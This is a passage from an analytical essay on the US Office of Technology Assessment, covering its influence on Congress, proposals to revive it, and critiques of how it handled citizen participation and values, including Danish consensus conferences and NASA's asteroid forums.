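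The finding also complicates Bimber's account of neutrality as a strategy. OTA's leaders believed in neutrality but had not made it a written rule, and their staff disagreed about what it required. Some analysts thought OTA prohibited every kind of recommendation, while others thought it preferred them when the evidence was strong enough. One former project director wanted reports to be designed to bring about change. Most of the congressional staff warned that recommendations were risky for OTA, but many also said that when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one option, OTA should honestly tell Congress so.

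### How much any report can change

Political scientists have generally doubted that analysis changes many decisions in Congress. Patashnik and Peck's *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2014) cites studies by David Whiteman (1995) and Nancy Shulock (1999) as finding that reports had little independent effect on what legislators did. It draws some of the reasons from Carol Weiss's 1989 work on how Congress uses analysis: committees' jurisdictions overlap, much business takes place by word of mouth, and laws emerge from compromise and vote trading.

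Shulock went further, arguing that legislators use analysis to frame their arguments, justify decisions and show that they reached those decisions in a respectable way. On that view, a speech that quotes an OTA report is poor evidence that the report changed the speaker's mind.

Patashnik and Peck reply that critics set too strict a test by imagining a legislature that agrees on a goal, weighs the evidence and picks the best solution, which no democratic body does. Patashnik and Peck divide policy analysis into eight tasks, including defining a problem, assembling evidence, projecting outcomes and explaining a decision to the public, and argue that Congress does some of them better than others. They also think members have selfish reasons to want analysis, because a member who knows what a bill will do is less likely to be embarrassed by its effects and can more safely claim credit for it.

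Both of Blair's examples fit this description. Dingell needed to know whether competition would bring down the electricity system, and members needed to know how a clean air provision would affect their states. OTA could help with either question without choosing a policy for them.

But the looser test is too easy to pass. If a contribution to any of eight tasks counts as influence, almost any competent report will pass. Patashnik and Peck's survey can't settle how much OTA achieved either, because they questioned 162 Washington-area policy analysts about Congress's performance in general, in 2013, eighteen years after OTA closed.

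Fuel economy offers a rough test of whether OTA would have had more influence if it had made firmer recommendations. Its 1991 report on cars set out the trade-offs between stricter standards and other policies. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, recommended specific standards in a study published soon afterwards. In 2006 Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Committee on Science, still complained that Congress ignored good evidence on fuel economy because it was politically inconvenient. Boehlert had voted to keep OTA, but he thought its admirers often mistook disagreement for ignorance, and he called it a dangerous fallacy to believe that "if you knew what I know, you would think like I think".

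How Congress managed after OTA closed could, in principle, show how much influence the office had had. At the same hearing, Albert Teich of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said he could not say what had been lost, though he supposed the country would have been better off with the office. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican physicist who had opposed the closure, thought Congress had coped "not particularly well, but not particularly badly, either".

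### Why a late report could still matter

Congressional staff complained to the 1993 team that reports often came too late for the mark-up, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill. OTA caused some of these delays by promising schedules it could not keep. In other cases the committee had requested the report too late.

A late report was not necessarily wasted, however. Many bills fail in the Congress that first considers them, and their sponsors try again in the next one. The technical facts usually change more slowly than the politics, so a committee can return to an old report when the subject comes up again, and OTA's specialists were often still there to update it. OTA's reviewers knew of several laws, enacted up to about five years after a report, that showed many signs of its work. The electricity study was similarly published in one Congress and followed by a law in the next.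 These resemblances do not prove that OTA caused the results, but critics cannot treat every missed mark-up as a failure.

Some reports did come out faster. OTA finished *Exploring the Moon and Mars* in about six months and its fuel economy study, which had one person working on it, in about 15. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject. The team suggested more experiments with shorter assessments, but warned that interim products would delay the main report. One outside expert urged OTA to resist short-term requests altogether, arguing that nowhere else in the federal government could people sit and think about longer-term issues.

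### What Blair would change

Blair (2021), in *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, applies six tests to scientific advice from OTA, the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the National Research Council. The advice must be authoritative, objective and independent to be credible, and it must also be relevant, useful and timely to suit Congress. Judging by the 1993 review, OTA's main weaknesses were in usefulness and timeliness.

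Blair told the House Committee on Science in 2006 that, after a major blackout, the National Research Council could assemble experts who would agree on how to make the grid more reliable. But Congress might also want to compare the economic, social and environmental consequences of several futures for the industry, from a centrally controlled national grid to full deregulation. Experts are unlikely to agree on those, and Blair said no organisation readily available to Congress was making such comparisons.

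This describes OTA's purpose well, but the 1993 team found that comparing options was what OTA did least well. Only nine of the 18 reports compared their options with one another. An office that simply copied OTA's methods would be weakest at comparing options, which Blair sees as the greatest need.

His suggestions to Statecraft deal mostly with other problems. He wants a revived office to serve ordinary members as well as committee leaders, perhaps through an information network shared with the Congressional Research Service. He thinks it should give short answers on request and reserve full assessments for technologies that bring transformational change. Online meetings and a wider network of consultants around the country could speed up the work. He would keep OTA's mix of permanent staff and temporary staff, whom managers could replace as subjects changed. He also sees value in working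 with the Government Accountability Office, which is good at auditing existing programmes.

Blair would also give the Advisory Council a larger role in looking ahead, and he has considered an annual report on the state of science and technology. He would accept a new unit inside an existing agency but thinks restarting OTA would be easier, since the law authorising it is still in place. In his view, the Government Accountability Office's technology assessments have not reproduced OTA's strengths in peer review and access to experts.

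Faster answers, service to more members and more foresight would all compete for the same staff. Blair recognises the tension between foresight and committee requests, and he says a list of priorities like Peterson's could be useful if the office had the resources.

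## Whether the office left out citizens and value judgments

None of Blair's suggested changes would bring ordinary citizens into OTA's studies. Jathan Sadowski regards their absence as a failure. His 2015 article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, is otherwise fairly admiring, and treats the office as a blueprint for making technology assessment politically accountable. He traces its origins to federal reports that began in 1929. Kunkle's account starts three decades later, with disputes over scientific advice. Sadowski then examines how OTA balanced speed, depth, scope and the period its studies covered. Finally, he uses a public values framework to judge the office by the values that citizens expect it to serve, and concludes that it made too little room for participation.

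Critics often combine three complaints that need different evidence. Sadowski's is that OTA heard organised interests but not lay citizens. Another is that any choice of topic, evidence and criteria involves values. A third is that OTA hid those choices by presenting its reports as objective. Consulting laypeople would not necessarily resolve the third complaint, because the wording of the question they were given could still hide someone else's values, and an office could state its values openly without consulting them.

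### What Congress meant by public participation

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a legislative history that Congressional Research Service staff compiled in about 1974, records how the public's share of the proposed Board shrank. Daddario's 1967 bill gave public members all five seats. A 1970 bill gave them seven of 13, and the 1971 version gave them four, which the Brooks amendment later removed.

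Ordinary citizens lost less than these numbers suggest. The 1970 and 1971 bills defined public members as people eminent in science or engineering, experienced in running technological activities, or qualified by their contributions to education or public affairs. The Act used much the same definition for the Advisory Council, which in any case had little power. The Senate also weakened public access to OTA's work. The House bill had required the office to make its reports freely available, but the final Act only permitted it.

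Witnesses disagreed about what participation should involve. Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, argued that assessment was not a job for experts. He thought the public, through its elected representatives, should decide which risks to accept after hearing advocates argue against a technology. Laurence Tribe wanted "surrogate" representatives to speak for people too scattered to find their own spokesmen, though he would have kept some stages confidential. Harvey Brooks of Harvard warned that complete openness at every stage would destroy the integrity of the process. In 1972, Senator Kennedy asked for an amendment to let conservation groups, public service law firms and other citizens' groups submit information.

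These proposals dealt mainly with hearings, advocates and access, and Kennedy's list was mostly organised groups. Sadowski can reasonably hold OTA to a more demanding standard, but Congress had never promised that the office would set up citizens' panels.

### Whom OTA consulted

For *Citizen Participation in Technology Assessment*, Redelfs and Stanke (1987), two interns at OTA, surveyed its staff about their most recent projects. About 150 people received the questionnaire, and 43 replied. Respondents reported involving powerful, organised groups far more than unorganised people whom a technology might affect. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the importance of consulting experts at 4.6 on average, direct contact with affected members of the public at 2.1, and opinion surveys at 1.6.

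Outsiders had the most say once a draft existed. More than 60 per cent of the staff who answered rated participation high or very high in the review of their reports, but only 23 per cent did so for formulating policy options. The sample is small and staff were describing their own work, but people answering a survey about participation are more likely to exaggerate it than to understate it, so the low scores are fairly convincing.

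Redelfs and Stanke also found that some project teams involved unorganised groups a good deal and others hardly at all. The best predictor was whether a team had set out to give less powerful interests a chance to influence policy. Staff said that time and money limited them less than the nature of the technology and their own view of how useful participation was. This suggests that OTA could have involved these groups more under its existing rules if more of its staff had wanted to.

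The office made one broad appeal for ideas, in 1978 under Peterson, when it asked more than 5,000 people to suggest subjects for its list of priority topics. But it started with its own advisers, contractors and panel members and found others through them, so many of the people it asked probably already followed science policy.

Former staff have generally replied that OTA was participatory. In *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, OTA said it had worked to reflect the public's views fairly, and pointed to its advisory panels of stakeholders and experts. *The demise of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* lists "broad participation" among the office's hallmarks. *Filling the Policy Vacuum Created by OTA’s Demise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praises a process that served stakeholder interests "in an open and participatory way".

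The panels were more limited than this language implies. Redelfs and Stanke, drawing partly on a 1982 account by Fred Wood of OTA, describe groups of 12 to 20 people whose role was strictly advisory. In its 1993 review, OTA listed even its analysis of organised stakeholders among its weaknesses.

The staff's replies show that OTA listened to competing interests, but they do not answer the complaint that it left out lay citizens. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Richard Sclove (2010) distinguishes lay citizens from the representatives of unions or environmental groups, who often have considerable technical expertise and focus on their organisation's concerns. He imagines OTA studying cars, air conditioning and suburban streets before they became common. The consumer representative would ask about cost, the union representative about jobs and the environmentalist about pollution, but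 nobody would ask whether neighbours might stop talking to one another.

The example is hypothetical, and a layperson might have missed the point too. Sclove himself names an expert, the critic Lewis Mumford, who was writing about the social effects of technology at the time. Sclove has better evidence from Canada, where Thomas Berger led a 1970s inquiry into a proposed Arctic gas pipeline. Berger's staff visited 35 remote settlements and recorded testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents. According to a staff member, Inuit hunters improved the inquiry's understanding even of technical subjects such as oil spills and how ice scours the seabed. These witnesses contributed because they knew the place, which is a reason to consult affected communities rather than a random sample of the nation.

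### Whether an assessment can be free of values

Sclove founded the Loka Institute, which campaigns for democratic control of science and technology, so he writes as an advocate. He nevertheless credits OTA with rigorous, non-partisan reports that were worth the money. He thinks OTA was right to use values in its assessments but should have said which ones it was using. He objects that its analysts routinely judged technologies by efficiency, productivity, economic growth, health, environmental protection and national security without acknowledging that these were values. Most people accept these values, but some don't. The philosopher Albert Borgmann, for example, has argued that the pursuit of convenience and efficiency impoverishes a culture.

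He is right about the choice of questions and criteria, since an analyst cannot determine from facts about a technology alone which of its effects deserve study. But that does not make every finding a value judgment. Whether a laser can destroy a missile in flight does not depend on anyone's politics, although the decision to judge missile defence against a standard of near perfection might.

The charge that OTA hid its values is harder to prove. The office called its reports objective, but it set out several options and left Congress to choose among them, which exposed some of the value judgments. Its choice of options could still hide other judgments. OTA's reviewers found in 1993 that few reports included the option of a smaller federal role, and a conservative could fairly call that an undeclared preference. Considering the values Sclove described as neglected, such as community life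 and democratic structure, would not have answered that complaint.

Sclove suggests that reports should name their criteria, analyse a subject from several moral standpoints, or include minority opinions. These changes would not require involving lay citizens, but they would be politically risky. If Bimber is right that OTA survived by giving nobody a reason to attack it, its staff had little to gain from stating values that some members of Congress would reject.

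Sclove also complains that OTA handled costs, safety and technical feasibility better than ethical, psychological and political effects, and that it usually studied one class of technology at a time. He found that only one of the 41 studies and reports it published in 1994 dealt reasonably fully with how several classes of technology interact; its subject was sustainable development in poor countries. Committees requested most of the work, so they may have been partly responsible for its narrowness. He concedes that lay panels would not fix the problem unless their organisers deliberately put such interactions on the agenda.

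### The Danish model

Sclove's alternative comes from Europe, where a dozen countries and the European Parliament had set up assessment offices by 2010, partly in imitation of OTA. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, his shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the number of agencies as 18. Their best-known participatory method is the consensus conference, pioneered in the late 1980s by the Danish Board of Technology, an office serving the Danish parliament.

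The Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Typically 100 to 200 replied, and the Board chose about 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of or interest in the subject. They spent two weekends reading background papers and drafting questions, which the Board used to select expert witnesses. At a four-day public forum in the parliament building, the citizens heard and cross-examined the experts and then wrote a report on where they agreed and disagreed. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not comment on its substance.

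The results were often more nuanced than those of a poll. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, but saw no significant ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields. Sclove credits earlier conferences with influencing Danish limits on food irradiation and on genetic screening by employers and insurers. Simon Joss interviewed members of the Danish parliament and found them generally appreciative.

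Sclove goes further and calls the years after 1995, when Europe kept its offices and the United States did not, "something of a natural experiment". It is a poor experiment because European politics and regulation differed from American practice in many other ways, which could also explain the stricter European rules on chemicals and genetically modified food that he cites among his evidence. His examples also mix expert and participatory assessment, so they cannot show what the citizens added.

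### The NASA asteroid forums

Sclove proposed an American network to run similar exercises. Universities, science museums and policy groups formed it in 2010 as Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). NASA gave ECAST a cooperative agreement to hold forums on the agency's Asteroid Initiative, which included a plan to redirect an asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, called for participants who reflected the diversity of each host region in its project plan, *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA’s Asteroid Initiative*. ECAST's *Informing NASA’s Asteroid Initiative* (2014) invited adults to a nine-to-five Saturday forum, in Phoenix on 8 November or in Boston a week later. CSPO's *Informing NASA’s Asteroid Initiative* counts more than 250 participants, aged 18 to 82, including those in a weeklong online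 forum. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* reports 100 participants in the two cities.

Participants received written background material and joined facilitated discussions. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) lists the subjects as planetary defence, the redirect mission and scenarios for a journey to Mars. *Bridging the Expert and Citizen Divide*, the organisers' own paper, says they wanted to learn people's values and preferences about ways of detecting, deflecting and retrieving asteroids, and about NASA's framework for planning for Mars. All these subjects came from NASA's existing programme. Sclove warns that powerful institutions can narrow a lay discussion by deciding how to frame it. This risk is greatest when the topic is the sponsor's own plans.

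The organisers delivered the participants' views to NASA, but this does not show that those views influenced the agency. NASA could have made the choice participants preferred for its own engineering reasons. Showing an effect would require knowing what officials intended before the forums and what they changed afterwards.

The people involved have also written much of the record. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* relies on the experiences of NASA employees, ECAST members and participants. ECAST (2015), the full report on the forums, names David Guston of Arizona State University as principal investigator. Guston also reviewed Sclove's report before publication and has written with Sadowski about assessment after OTA. The American case for participation depends heavily on people who organise it, though their shared commitments do not make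 them wrong.

### Whether Congress could use citizens' panels

Sclove says participatory exercises take two to 12 months, compared with about two years for an OTA report. But participating citizens mostly rely on research that experts have already done, so for a new technology that nobody has studied, Congress would need the expert report as well.

Cost is a similar problem. Sclove estimates that a consensus conference with 24 participants would cost $400,000 to $800,000 in the United States, compared with $700,000 to $1.4 million for an OTA study. He wants lay panels to complement expert work, so the cost of a panel would be added to that of a study. At OTA's output of 20 to 30 assessments a year, a panel for each would have added between $8 million and $24 million to a budget that he puts at $31 million in inflation-adjusted dollars. A revived office could afford panels only for selected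 subjects, presumably those on which people's values differ most.

Fifteen or 24 people cannot represent a country statistically, however carefully the organisers choose them. Sclove's report is inconsistent about how participants are selected. He tells sceptics in Congress that they are randomly chosen rather than self-selected, but in describing the Danish method he says that they volunteer and do not form a random sample. The NASA organisers also relied on volunteers. A panel need not mirror the population to reveal considerations that experts have missed, but it gives much weaker evidence of what informed Americans in general would want.

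Several members of Congress wondered whether citizens' panels would usurp their authority or duplicate public hearings. Sclove replies that the panels only advise, that hearings mostly attract experts and organised groups, and that members who talk to lobbyists every day can hardly feel threatened by ordinary people. This settles the formal objection about authority. But an official report that informed citizens prefer one policy would work much like a recommendation, and members who disagreed would have to explain why to their voters, which is the kind of pressure OTA avoided.

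Green's 1969 argument is also a bigger problem for Sclove than the complaint about duplication, because voters elect members of Congress to make these value judgments and can vote them out. Sclove's best answer is that few members have time to learn about an emerging technology, and none can know what constituents would think of something that does not yet exist. That supports using panels early, before parties and interest groups have taken positions.

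Sclove thinks OTA closed partly because it had never built a public following, which participation might have helped it do. In Denmark, about 35 per cent of the public had become acquainted with consensus conferences by 1995, after a decade of them and hundreds of local debates. OTA would have needed a comparable effort across a far larger country. Sclove doubted that Congress would welcome the idea soon, and he expected the staff of any new congressional office to avoid risks because they would remember what happened to OTA. He therefore considered an independent network more promising in the short run.

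### Assessment without a central office

The network joined other groups doing technology assessment in the United States. Sadowski and Guston, in *Technology Assessment in the USA*, found assessment in government agencies, think tanks, universities and even magazines, but the links between these groups were too weak for them to count as a network. The Government Accountability Office had produced only seven technology assessments since 2002. The National Academies, which published two to three hundred reports a year, came closest to replacing OTA.

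Spreading assessment work across many organizations partly addresses the complaint about hidden values. Think tanks often declare their ideological positions, and a presidential bioethics commission wrote openly about justice and individual rights. Sadowski and Guston also see a benefit in no single method crowding out the others. But nobody coordinates the choice of subjects or ensures that the results reach legislators, and the work clusters around a few themes such as privacy and nanotechnology.

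Executive agencies have been the main users of participatory assessment. CSPO's *Workshop Report* (2023), based on a December 2021 meeting of practitioners and people from federal agencies, recommends it to agency leaders as a way to identify and respond to public values. An agency that commissions a forum on its own programme, as NASA did, decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. Agency-sponsored citizens' forums therefore do not resolve Senator Bartlett's 1963 objection that Congress heard about programmes from the people who ran them.
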